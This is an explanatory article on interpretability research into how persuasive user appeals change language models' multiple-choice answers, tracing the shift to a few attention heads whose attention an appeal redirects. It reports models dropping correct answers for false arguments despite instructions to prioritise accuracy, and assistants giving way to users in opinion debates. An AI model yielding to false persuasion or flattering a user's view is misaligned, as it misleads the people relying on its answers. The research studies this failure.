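# How persuasion changes a language model's answers: attention heads and the weighing of evidence

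## What attention heads are and how their role is tested

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using numerical weights learned in training. It can answer a factual question correctly, then answer it wrongly when the question comes with an appeal, a passage that argues for one answer by logic, credibility or emotion. Experiments from 2026 trace part of this switch to a few attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. These heads copy whichever answer option they attend to. It is harder to determine whether this finding also shows that the model does not weigh evidence, because that depends on what attention heads do and what experiments with them can establish.

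In an invented example, a model gets the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options A. Melbourne, B. Canberra, C. Perth and D. Sydney, and it answers B. It then gets the same question with a few sentences about Sydney's size, fame and government offices before the options, and it answers D.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, built pairs of prompts on this pattern. In the clean prompt, the user's last message opens by saying they have no preferred answer. In the persuasive prompt, the user argues for a wrong option, called the persuasion target, and ends by saying they are confident the model will agree. Both prompts otherwise have the same content, including the order of the options, the request for a single letter, and a standing instruction to put factual accuracy above agreement with the user.

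The model's weights, including whatever they store about Canberra, are the same with and without the appeal, so the difference in its answers must come from what it computes from the text. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the problem that fact-editing methods address by finding an association stored in the weights and rewriting it. Here the weights have no faulty entry to rewrite, because they give the right answer on the clean prompt.

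### From text to a one-letter answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them:

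$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{(outputs of the attention heads)} + \text{(output of the MLP)}$$

Here *i* is the token position and *ℓ* the layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without using any other position. Only attention heads carry information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the line break after "Canberra" can therefore reflect the question and any appeal that came before the options, but not the lines for Perth and Sydney, which come later.

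The model computes its answer from the final vector at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest logit. Anything the model computes about Canberra at the Canberra line can affect the answer only if it reaches the last token through at least one attention head.

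In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with "Answer: (" so that the next token would naturally be a bare letter. Otherwise the model would have spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens, and the logit of any one of them would have understated the model's preference for that answer.

The final vector is the sum of every component's contribution. If researchers hold one overall scaling factor fixed, they can multiply each contribution separately by the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, and measure how much that component adds to the logit for B. This amount is the component's direct effect. Its total effect also includes its effects on later components, and the two can differ widely.

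### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head does two separable things. At each position *i* it assigns a score to every position *j* up to and including *i*, and it turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j\right)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\left(r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_k\right)}$$

The head computes a query from the vector at the receiving position and a key from the vector at each candidate position. The matrix W_QK, learned during training, determines which queries match which keys. This half of the head, called the query-key circuit, sets where the head attends.

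The other half is the output-value circuit. It has its own fixed matrix, W_OV, and it sets what the head writes:

$$\text{output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

If nearly all the attention falls on one position, the head's output is close to a transformed copy of the vector there.

Changing a single score can change which option a head mostly copies. Suppose a head at the last token gives the end of the Canberra option line a score of 3 and the ends of the Melbourne, Perth and Sydney lines a score of 1 each, and ignore all other positions. Canberra then receives about 71% of the attention and each of the others just under 10%. If an appeal raises Sydney's score from 1 to 4, Sydney receives 68% and Canberra 25%. The head now mostly writes a copy of Sydney, although neither matrix has changed and the vector at the Canberra line may not have changed either.

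An appeal could also leave a head's attention weights unchanged but alter the vector at the attended position, so that the head copies different information from the same place. Researchers can distinguish this from a shift in attention by combining the attention weights from one run with the vectors from another.

The word "copy" describes what a head's output-value circuit does, not how its attention scores were produced. Those scores depend on vectors built by all the earlier layers, which may have compared the options with the question in detail or responded to little more than a repeated name. A copying head could transmit the result in either case.

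### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Four techniques recur in this research, and they support different conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and uses it to predict, for example, whether the model will choose the option at that position. If the probe does well on questions outside its training set, the vector contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but later layers may not use it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) add in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that an accurate probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the quantity of interest or results from it.

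Patching tests whether the model uses a component's output to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the component's output, then runs the model on the persuasive prompt and substitutes the recorded output. If the probability of "B" rises again, that component's output made a difference to the answer on that prompt. The result applies only to the prompts in the experiment and the contrast between them. Patching between a clean and a persuasive version of one question can detect the effects of what the appeal changed, but it can't detect components that behave the same way in both runs, even if the model needs them to answer at all.

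Patching clean activity into a disturbed run tests what is enough to restore the answer, while patching disturbed activity into a clean run tests what is enough to break it. Lieberum and colleagues point out that restoration tends to find a cross-section of the mechanism. Repairing one late stage can fix the answer even though every earlier stage remains disturbed, so a strong result shows that the effect passes through that stage, but not necessarily that it began there.

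Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to find out what depends on it. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but this may put the model into a state it never enters on real text. Many researchers instead substitute the component's output on an unrelated prompt, so that the numbers stay realistic but carry the wrong information. The choice of prompt adds noise, so they average over several.

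In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and watches the output. If the model picks Sydney more often as the push gets stronger, the push is enough to produce that choice. Appeals may still work differently, because a strong artificial push may have effects that no text would have. The evidence that appeals work the same way is stronger if pushes of equal size in random directions do nothing, and stronger still if an appeal by itself moves the activity along the chosen direction and reversing that movement brings the right answer back.

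### Compensation and the choice of measure

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing one part of a model often changes how the rest behaves, which patching and ablation both assume does not happen. The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time and measured how every later layer's direct effect on the leading answer changed.

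When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Some late MLPs, which pushed the leading answer's logit down in the intact model, pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of what was lost. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and that other researchers had suspected of causing the effect.

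A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter. This is less of a problem for large effects, because this kind of compensation mostly makes a component look less important than it is. The study tested whole layers, not single heads, so the 70% figure does not directly apply to removing one of the 1,024 heads in a model such as Llama 3 8B.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that nobody has altered. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, each layer tended to add a vector to the residual stream that partly opposed the one the previous layer had added. The models were processing ordinary text. The average cosine similarity between successive layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. Two unrelated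 vectors of 4,096 numbers would almost never have a similarity that low by chance. The pattern was absent in untrained models and emerged during pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in step.

This is a problem for anyone reading information out of a single layer, because a probe may detect a signal that the next layer cancels. The corrections were also unusually frequent at line breaks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.4 per line-break token, compared with 7.6 for an ordinary word such as "sustainability". Models tend to collect information about an option at the line break that follows it, so findings at those positions need a causal test more than most. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these corrections may also explain why steering often requires very large interventions.

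The choice of metric can also change an intervention's apparent effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies the metrics and methods used in patching. Suppose there are only two options and a patch raises the correct one's logit by 1 relative to the other. If the two logits were equal before the patch, the correct option's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If its logit was 5 lower, its probability rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. The patch has the same effect on logits in both cases, but its effect on probability is about twenty times as large in the first.

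Lieberum and colleagues compared the logit for the correct letter with the average over A, B, C and D, because they wanted to know which components pick out the right letter. Comparing it with the average over the whole vocabulary would also have given credit to components that only suppress other words, which makes the model more likely to answer with one of the four letters but doesn't help it choose the right one.

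### How models find the letter

That study is now mainly of historical interest, but later work on multiple-choice questions builds on its findings. Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on six topics from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions. They examined how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, rather than how it determines which answer is correct. At the time, a model had to be large to do this step well. On the full benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, and 32% when scored on the answer text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on answer text. Models with three or four billion parameters can now do the task.

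The researchers ranked Chinchilla's components by direct effect and found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When they patched the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The most informative of the 32 heads were what they called correct-letter heads. From the last token, these attend to the label of the right option (the "B" in front of Canberra in the example above) and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend to the same letter whatever the answer, or about equally to all four, and most of these could not have found the right answer alone.

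A correct-letter head needs a query that matches the right label, and other heads supply the information for that query. One head in layer 24 stood out for its small direct effect and very large total effect. It attended from the last token to the end of the correct answer's text and passed on information that the correct-letter heads used to select a label. Lieberum and colleagues named heads of this type content gatherers. These heads sometimes divided their attention between the ends of different answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was uncertain which was right. The decision heads that Sun and colleagues later identified in persuaded models are similar in that they also attend to the ends of the option texts.

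The Chinchilla study acknowledged gaps in its account. Compressing the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions caused no loss of performance on normal questions, but when random capitals replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. On questions whose answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, which the study could not explain. Its work on the content gatherers was preliminary and did not establish how those heads come to attend to the right text.

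In January 2026 Wong and colleagues examined positions in the prompt before the last token. They trained a probe to identify the winning option from the vector at various positions in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, mainly on school science questions. In the middle layers, the probe could already do this at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". At the tokens just before the reply, it could do so only in later layers.

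To test what the probe was detecting, Wong and colleagues kept the option texts in order but reassigned their letters, so that Canberra, for example, would still come second but might now be labeled D. At the line break after the options, the probe still identified the position of the chosen text but not its new letter. Near the reply, it identified the new letter but not the position. They infer that the model first selects an option by its content and later binds that selection to a letter.

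Their patching results complicate the account of the first stage. They scored each patch by how far it restored the correct letter's logit in a disturbed run, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery to the clean run's value. When they patched only the part of the vector that the winner probe reads, the score was close to 0 at the line break after the options and above 1 at the opening bracket just before the letter. So although the probe could read the winner at the end of the options, the activity it read there did not control the reply.

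Signals at the individual options did have an effect. A second probe read, from the line break after each option, whether the model would choose that option. The researchers swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. They then edited the signals along this probe's single direction, giving the wrong option, which now had the original letter, the reading that the right answer had in the clean run, and giving the right answer the wrong option's reading. This recovered 87% of the gap for the original letter in Llama and 45% in Qwen. Later heads may draw directly on these signals rather than on a single verdict stored after the last option. However, Wong and colleagues warn against relying on the contrast between the two experiments, because one altered a single direction and the other a larger subspace.

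None of their prompts contained an appeal, and all followed one format, but the result identifies a specific place where persuasion could act. An appeal that comes before the options can influence the vector at the end of every option line, and a change in those vectors can alter the reply before the model has bound any option to a letter.

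## Finding the heads through which false appeals change answers

Sun and colleagues tested every attention head in four open models to find those through which a false appeal changes the model's answer.

### The questions, the appeals and the prompt

Sun and colleagues took their material from FARM, a dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built for *The Earth is Flat because…*, which studies how often chatbots accept false claims in conversation. Xu and colleagues chose simple factual questions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could answer correctly from memory. For the part that Sun and colleagues used, GPT-4 expanded each question to four answer options and picked the most suitable wrong one for the appeals to argue for. It also wrote nine appeals for that option: three logical, three based on the speaker's credibility and three emotional.

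One question asks which figure in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The right answer is Jonah, and the appeals are meant to change it to Noah. The logical appeal cites marine palaeontology and claims that the only whale able to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. The credibility appeal is written as if by someone who has spent a lifetime studying the Bible's original languages. The emotional appeal asks the reader to imagine people's surprise on hearing that Noah had survived a whale as well as a flood. All of this is invented, but the claim about whales would be relevant evidence if it were true. A model that changes its answer because of that claim may be accepting false evidence rather than ignoring evidence.

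The set has 489 questions, which make 4,401 question-appeal pairs. FARM gave each question a "don't know" option, but Sun and colleagues offered only A to D, so a model that became unsure after reading an appeal could not abstain.

Their prompt is a conversation of four messages. In the system message, the researchers instruct the model to put accuracy first and not to let the user's arguments or confidence determine the answer. The user then asks the question and tells the model to wait for the options. In the third message, which the researchers wrote for the model, the assistant agrees to reply with a single letter. In the last message, the user gives the appeal and then the options.

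The user presents the appeal as an argument for their own belief, so a model that switches to the wrong answer could be responding to the argument or to the user's stated opinion.

### How often the appeals worked

The four models were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B from Meta, Gemma 3 12B from Google, OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. They answered between 48% and 66% of the questions correctly on the clean prompt, fewer than GPT-4 had. For each model, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the appeals only on the questions it answered correctly without one.

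| Model | Correct on the clean prompt | Any wrong answer after an appeal | Persuasion target after an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.8% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.5% | 34.0% | 30.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.1% | 63.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.1% | 53.9% | 53.0% |

Nearly all of Qwen's wrong answers were the persuasion target, while about one in seven of OLMo's were some other wrong option. An appeal for Noah gives no reason to choose a third person, so these switches look more like general instability than persuasion. OLMo was also the least accurate of the four models on the clean prompt.

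Logical appeals lowered accuracy the most. On a few dozen questions that Sun and colleagues set aside for testing, Llama gave the right answer 41% of the time after a logical appeal, 59% after an emotional one and 61% after a credibility appeal. Logical appeals also produced the lowest accuracy in the other three models, though in Gemma and Qwen the gap to the next type was only about two percentage points. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared strategies in 20 combinations of model and dataset, and logical appeals misled the model most often in 15 of them. Models that respond to apparent evidence would be expected to show this pattern, but the types of appeal may also differ in other ways, such as how often they name the target.

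Larger models also give way to arguments, at least on matters of opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 mostly contested topics, with another model playing the user. They looked for topics on which an assistant took a side when the user had none, then had a simulated user argue the opposite side for five turns. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, the assistant ended up on the user's side in 71% of 200 cases. When either of two weaker models played the user, it did so in about 59% of cases.

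The assistants varied widely in how often they switched. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking did so in only 6% to 27% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in every case when Opus argued against it. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because changing position on a wealth tax after five rounds of argument is not necessarily a mistake. The measurements are also noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, both runs gave the same verdict 79% of the time.

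### Scoring every head

Sun and colleagues patched the heads one at a time from the clean run into the persuasive run, and only at the last token. A head's restoration score is the average rise in the probability of the correct letter:

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_n^{\text{patched}(h)} - p_n^{\text{persuaded}}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of question–appeal pairs, and each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter, with and without the patch to head *h*. Suppose an appeal for Sydney lowers the probability of B, the letter for Canberra, from 90% to 5%. If patching one head raises it to 50%, that head scores 45 percentage points on this pair.

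For this, the researchers narrowed the 4,401 pairs to those from the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly on the clean prompt, which left 1,179 pairs per model. They then kept only the pairs in which the appeal moved the model from the right answer to the persuasion target. They also required the model's chosen letter to lead every other option by at least 10 percentage points in both runs, because small numerical differences between graphics processors could reverse a near-tie.

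In the table, L17H24 means head 24 in layer 17, counting both from zero. Scores are in percentage points.

| Model | Heads tested | Pairs kept (questions) | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 277 (64) | 47.3 (L17H24) | 12.0 (L30H27) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 768 | 142 (40) | 65.7 (L29H11) | 12.5 (L28H6) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 483 (77) | 36.4 (L18H19) | 11.4 (L18H18) |
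| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 373 (62) | 36.1 (L24H31) | 28.4 (L24H29) |

Sun and colleagues use the term "decision heads" for the top head in each of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, and the top two in Qwen. All five are about half to two thirds of the way through their model's layers.

Luck can't explain gaps this large in the first three models, although the highest of a thousand scores tends to be high partly by luck. The 95% confidence interval is 41.8 to 53.0 for Llama's top head and 9.8 to 14.6 for its second. The interval for Gemma's top head is much wider, 51.7 to 79.4, because its 142 pairs come from only 40 questions.

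Patching both of Qwen's decision heads at once raised the probability of the correct letter by 79.7 percentage points. In the same run, patching them separately raised it by 28.0 and 36.0 points, which add up to only 64. The softmax probably explains the difference. After a successful appeal, the wrong letter's logit in Qwen is usually far above the correct letter's, and patching one head often leaves the correct letter behind, with a probability still close to zero. Patching both heads more often puts it ahead.

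### A corner for each option

Sun and colleagues next looked for what in a decision head's output changed the model's answer. This output is a vector of thousands of numbers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each decision head's outputs. The analysis pooled outputs from clean and persuasive prompts, including prompts on which the model had resisted the appeal.

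Three directions accounted for most of the variation. In Llama's L17H24, they accounted for 38%, 27% and 20%, while the fourth accounted for only 2%. The top three totaled 85% in Llama, 80% in Gemma, 70% in OLMo, and 81% and 72% in Qwen's two heads.

The researchers plotted the outputs along these three directions and found four clusters, one for each letter the model went on to choose. The clusters sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. In the example about Australia's capital, the head's output would lie near the B corner on the clean prompt and near the D corner after a successful appeal for Sydney.

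The tetrahedron is less surprising than it may sound, since any four points fit in three dimensions, and four points that are about equally far apart always form a tetrahedron. It is more informative that the clusters are compact and that the head's output varies little in other directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of the clusters with the distances between them:

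$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\max_{d \neq c}\frac{S_c + S_d}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_d \rVert}$$

Here *μ* is the centre of an option's cluster and *S* is the average distance of its points from that centre. For each option *c*, the formula uses whichever other option *d* is hardest to tell apart from it. Lower values mean tighter and better separated clusters. For Llama's decision head, the index was 0.37 within the three directions and 44 in all the remaining ones. The contrast was smallest for OLMo, at 0.75 and 9.9. The researchers also looked at 16 other heads per model, spread across the layers, and the examples they plotted showed much weaker clustering.

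The corners are the same for every question, so they must stand for something that recurs across questions, such as the letter B or the second place in the list, rather than a specific answer like Canberra or Jonah. The prompts can't separate letter from position because, unlike those of Wong and colleagues, they always list the options in the order A to D.

A pattern in a head's output might have no effect on the answer, so Sun and colleagues repeated the patching with only part of the output:

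$$a^{\text{patched}} = a^{\text{persuaded}} + P\left(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{persuaded}}\right)$$

The vectors *a* are the head's outputs in the two runs. The matrix *P* selects the part of their difference that lies either within the three main directions or in all the others. The table compares patching each part with patching the whole output. It gives changes in the probability of the correct letter, in percentage points.

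| Patched head | Whole output | Three main directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | +47.4 | +50.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | +65.9 | +80.0 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | +36.4 | +33.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, both heads | +79.7 | +81.7 | +0.3 |

The three main directions restore about as much as the whole output, and the others restore almost nothing. This is stronger evidence than the plots because it ties position within the tetrahedron to the model's answer. In Gemma, patching only the three main directions works better than patching the whole output by 14 points, although patching the other directions alone barely changes the probability. Later layers respond to the combination of the two parts, so the effects of patching each part separately do not add up to the effect of patching both.

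The jump from one corner to another looks cleaner than it would without the filter, which had already removed successful appeals that ended in a near-tie. An output partway between two corners would be most likely in those cases.

### Whether only a few heads matter

These results support the claim that very few heads account for much of the change, but the exact number depends partly on the measure. Restoration scores are changes in probability, which can exaggerate a head's importance relative to other heads when that head moves the correct letter just far enough to overtake the wrong one.

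Sun and colleagues also report the average change in the correct letter's logit, and the decision heads stand out less by this measure. In Llama, the top head's score is almost four times the next head's when measured by probability, but only 2.4 times when measured by logit. The ratio falls from 5.3 to 2.8 in Gemma and from 3.2 to 2.1 in OLMo. The ranking at the top stays the same in all three models.

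Qwen's effect is more spread out across heads on either measure. Its third head scores 21.9 percentage points, which would clearly rank second in any of the other models. In logits, its top three heads raise the correct letter by 8.3, 7.0 and 6.5, and the fourth by only 3.8. There is no obvious gap after the second head, so stopping at two is partly a matter of convenience.

Patching a single decision head also recovers only part of the lost probability. In a follow-up experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the appeals described the target without naming it, patching recovered 67% of the loss for Llama's decision head, 73% for Gemma's, 57% for OLMo's and about 35% for each of Qwen's. An appeal can reach the last token only through attention heads, so other heads must be involved in the rest of the loss.

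In Llama, these may include the nine heads ranked below the decision head, L17H24, which score between 4 and 12 percentage points each. Their scores add up to about 72, more than the decision head's 47, but that sum overstates their independent role. Some, such as L30H27 and L31H1, come long after layer 17, and their clean outputs may partly reflect what the decision head had already written in the clean run. Others are in layers 14 and 15, before the decision head, so they can't reflect its output. In a later experiment, Sun and colleagues selected four more heads in Llama, and one each in Gemma and OLMo, as "auxiliary" decision heads.

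The choice of pairs limits the claim further. The scores come from 12% of the 1,179 candidate pairs in Gemma and 41% in OLMo, the highest share for any model. They don't cover appeals that made a model less confident without changing its answer, or appeals that pushed it to a wrong option other than the target. They also leave out every question that any of the four models got wrong on the clean prompt. These probably include many on which a model's knowledge was weak, and an appeal might work differently on those questions.

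Even for the remaining pairs, a high restoration score doesn't show that the appeal would have failed without that head. It also doesn't show whether the head wrote the wrong corner because it attended to a different option or because the same place held different information.

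## How these heads copy an option and what directs their attention

Sun and colleagues argue that an appeal acts on a decision head mostly by changing where the head attends. They first looked at what the option lines already contain when the head attends to them, and then restored only the head's attention.

### The code that the heads pass on

A decision head affects the answer almost entirely through the three main directions of its output. Sun and colleagues therefore asked which parts of an option token's vector can reach those directions. If *P* is the projection onto them, the relevant part of the output-value circuit is

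$$C = P\,W_{OV}$$

In Llama, this matrix maps 4,096 numbers to a three-dimensional vector, so its output depends on at most three directions in its input. The number three follows from the choice of *P* and would hold for any head. The researchers still had to find out what the option tokens contain along those three directions.

Before the head acts, the option tokens already form four clusters there, one for each option, in roughly the same tetrahedral arrangement as the head's outputs. The vector at the line break after "Canberra" contains a code for the letter B or for second place in the list, and the output-value circuit only has to carry it to the last token. This code identifies the option but doesn't indicate whether it is right.

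Sun and colleagues tested how accurately the circuit transmits the code for each option. They averaged the vectors of each option's tokens, applied W_OV, and compared the results with the head's average output for each choice. In Llama's decision head, the cosine similarity was above 0.94 for every matching pair. It was negative for every mismatched pair, averaging about −0.31, which is close to the cosine of −1/3 between lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to two of its corners. So the circuit passes on the code for B, for example, with almost no trace of the codes for A, C and D. Matching pairs also had the highest similarity in the other decision heads, but the strength of the match varied.

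The description of these heads as copying whichever token they attend to fits some models better than others. Sun and colleagues measured how tightly the contributions of individual option tokens cluster, weighting each token by the attention it received. The Davies–Bouldin index, where lower means tighter, was 0.23 in Llama, 0.39 in OLMo, 0.80 and 1.31 in Qwen's two heads, and 2.13 in Gemma. The total output of Gemma's decision head still forms tight clusters, with an index of 0.38, so the options may become clearly distinguishable only when the head adds up several tokens from the same option. The description is therefore a simplification for Gemma, though the head may still copy whichever option it attends to.

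Copying an option's code does not involve comparing an argument for Noah with what the model has stored about Jonah, but such a comparison could still help determine where the head attends.

### Restoring only the attention

The next experiment separates the two ways in which an appeal could act on a decision head. Sun and colleagues ran the persuasive prompt and gave one head the attention weights from the clean run, while leaving the vectors at all positions as the appeal had made them:

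$$\text{patched output} = \sum_{j} \alpha_{j}^{\text{clean}}\; W_{OV}\, r_j^{\text{persuaded}}$$

This patch should restore B if the appeal for Sydney worked by shifting the head's attention from Canberra to Sydney. If the appeal instead corrupted the code at the Canberra line, the patch would do little, because the head would attend to the right line but copy corrupted information from it.

Patching only the attention restored most of what patching the head's whole output had restored. The first two columns of figures give the rise in the probability of the correct letter, in percentage points. The last two give the attention-only effect as a share of the whole-output effect, first in probability and then in logits.

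| Head | Whole output | Attention only | Share (probability) | Share (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 89% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% | 83% |

Redirected attention therefore accounts for most of the effect in all five heads. The remainder is small in Llama and Gemma but reaches 30% in one of Qwen's heads. It has at least two possible sources. The appeal may have changed the vectors at the option lines, so that the head copies slightly different information from the same lines. The head may also attend to tokens outside the list of options, including the appeal itself, which the patch did not cover.

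The shares don't divide the effect exactly, because separate effects need not add up, as with the earlier patches of part of a head's output. They also describe only the effect that passes through each head, so they don't mean that redirecting one head accounts for 89% of what an appeal does to Llama.

The effect of these heads on the answer depends mostly on how they divide their attention among the listed options. In a follow-up with appeals that describe the target without naming it, Sun and colleagues kept the total attention on the list as it was in the persuasive run and changed only how the head divided it among the list's tokens. This ruled out a possibility that the earlier experiment had left open, that the patch worked by moving attention from the appeal to the options. The patch still restored 92% of the whole-output effect in Llama, 91% in Gemma, 80% in OLMo, and 77% and 83%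 in Qwen's two heads.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, also traced the prediction of a particular answer symbol in multiple-choice questions to the attention mechanisms of a few middle layers. They studied how models answer such questions successfully, which suggests that persuasive appeals act on a stage that models use even without persuasion.

### One score for each option

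An attention logit, *z_j*, is the score that a head at the last token, *T*, gives position *j* before the softmax. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix behind it, W_QK, can match up to 128 independent directions in the query with as many in the key. Sun and colleagues asked how well a single pair would do. They looked for one direction in the last token's vector, *u_q*, and one in the vectors at the candidate positions, *u_k*, each of length one, and discarded everything else. This is a rank-one approximation, and it makes the logit a product of three numbers:

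$$z_j \approx r_T^\top\left(u_q u_q^\top\right) W_{QK} \left(u_k u_k^\top\right) r_j = \underbrace{\left(u_q^\top r_T\right)}_{\text{query term}} \cdot \underbrace{\left(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k\right)}_{\text{coupling}} \cdot \underbrace{\left(u_k^\top r_j\right)}_{\text{key term}}$$

The query term measures how far the last token's vector points along *u_q*. It is the same for every option because there is only one last token. The coupling is also the same, because it depends on the model's weights and the two directions. Only the key term differs between options. If the product of the query term and the coupling is positive, the option with the highest key term gets the highest logit and the most attention. Sun and colleagues call *u_k* the option-routing feature.

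This example uses the question about Australia's capital again, with invented numbers. The query term is 2 and the coupling is 1.5, so every key term is multiplied by 3. The appeal for Sydney raises Sydney's key term from 0.4 to 1.5 and slightly lowers Canberra's. The attention columns cover only these four positions.

| Option | Key term, clean | Logit | Attention | Key term, after appeal | Logit | Attention |
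|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Melbourne | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2% |
| B. Canberra | 1.0 | 3.0 | 78% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11% |
| C. Perth | −0.3 | −0.9 | 2% | −0.3 | −0.9 | <1% |
| D. Sydney | 0.4 | 1.2 | 13% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 87% |

A modest change in one key term moves the head's output from near the B corner of the tetrahedron to near the D corner. The output shifts this abruptly because of the exponential in the softmax.

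A positive query term, by contrast, can sharpen or flatten the distribution of attention without changing the order of the options. If it fell from 2 to 1 after the appeal, Sydney would still lead, but with 64% of the attention instead of 87%. In the prompts that Sun and colleagues held back for testing, the query term was always positive for all five heads.

For each head, they chose the two directions that together best reproduced its real attention logits on a set of training prompts, both clean and successfully persuaded. The fit covered every token that the last token can attend to, including those in the question and the appeal. It did not use the model's answers or single out the options, so it did not build in a connection between the key term and the model's choice.

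The formula above omits a rotation that these models apply to each query and key. The amount of rotation depends on the token's position in the text, so the coupling varies somewhat with the distance between two tokens. Sun and colleagues kept the rotation when they fitted the directions. When they removed it from the full attention computation on the factual questions, the option with the most attention stayed the same in at least 98.6% of prompts for every head, so treating the coupling as constant introduces little error here.

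### How much one direction leaves out

The approximation is better at finding the most-attended token than at reproducing the whole attention pattern. On held-out factual questions, its three highest-ranked tokens overlapped with the three that received the most attention by 75% to 80%, depending on the head. On a second task, in which the models choose between web pages, the overlap ranged from 64% to 83%.

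Mistakes near the top of the ranking often matter little, because two tokens may receive almost the same attention. To measure their effect, Sun and colleagues compared the attention on the most-attended token with that on the token the approximation ranked first. On the factual questions, the average difference was less than 1.5 percentage points for every head except Gemma's, where it was 6.8. These measures cover all tokens in the prompt and do not directly count how often the approximation picks the head's preferred option. Confusing two tokens within the Canberra line, for example, could lower the overlap without affecting the answer.

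There are other reasons to doubt that one direction fully describes what these heads respond to. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space a head uses to match queries with keys into several low-dimensional parts, and attention scores are high where a query and a key align within these parts.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split the vectors at each position into features, which are directions that are active for recognisable kinds of content. An attention logit then becomes a sum of products, each with one feature from the query and one from the key.

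One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Two matches direct attention to the first "Sue". A feature for "Mary" in the query matches a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The researchers saw no strong contributions from the mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts, so describing the pattern takes at least two products of a query term and a key term. They call even that description a dramatic oversimplification.

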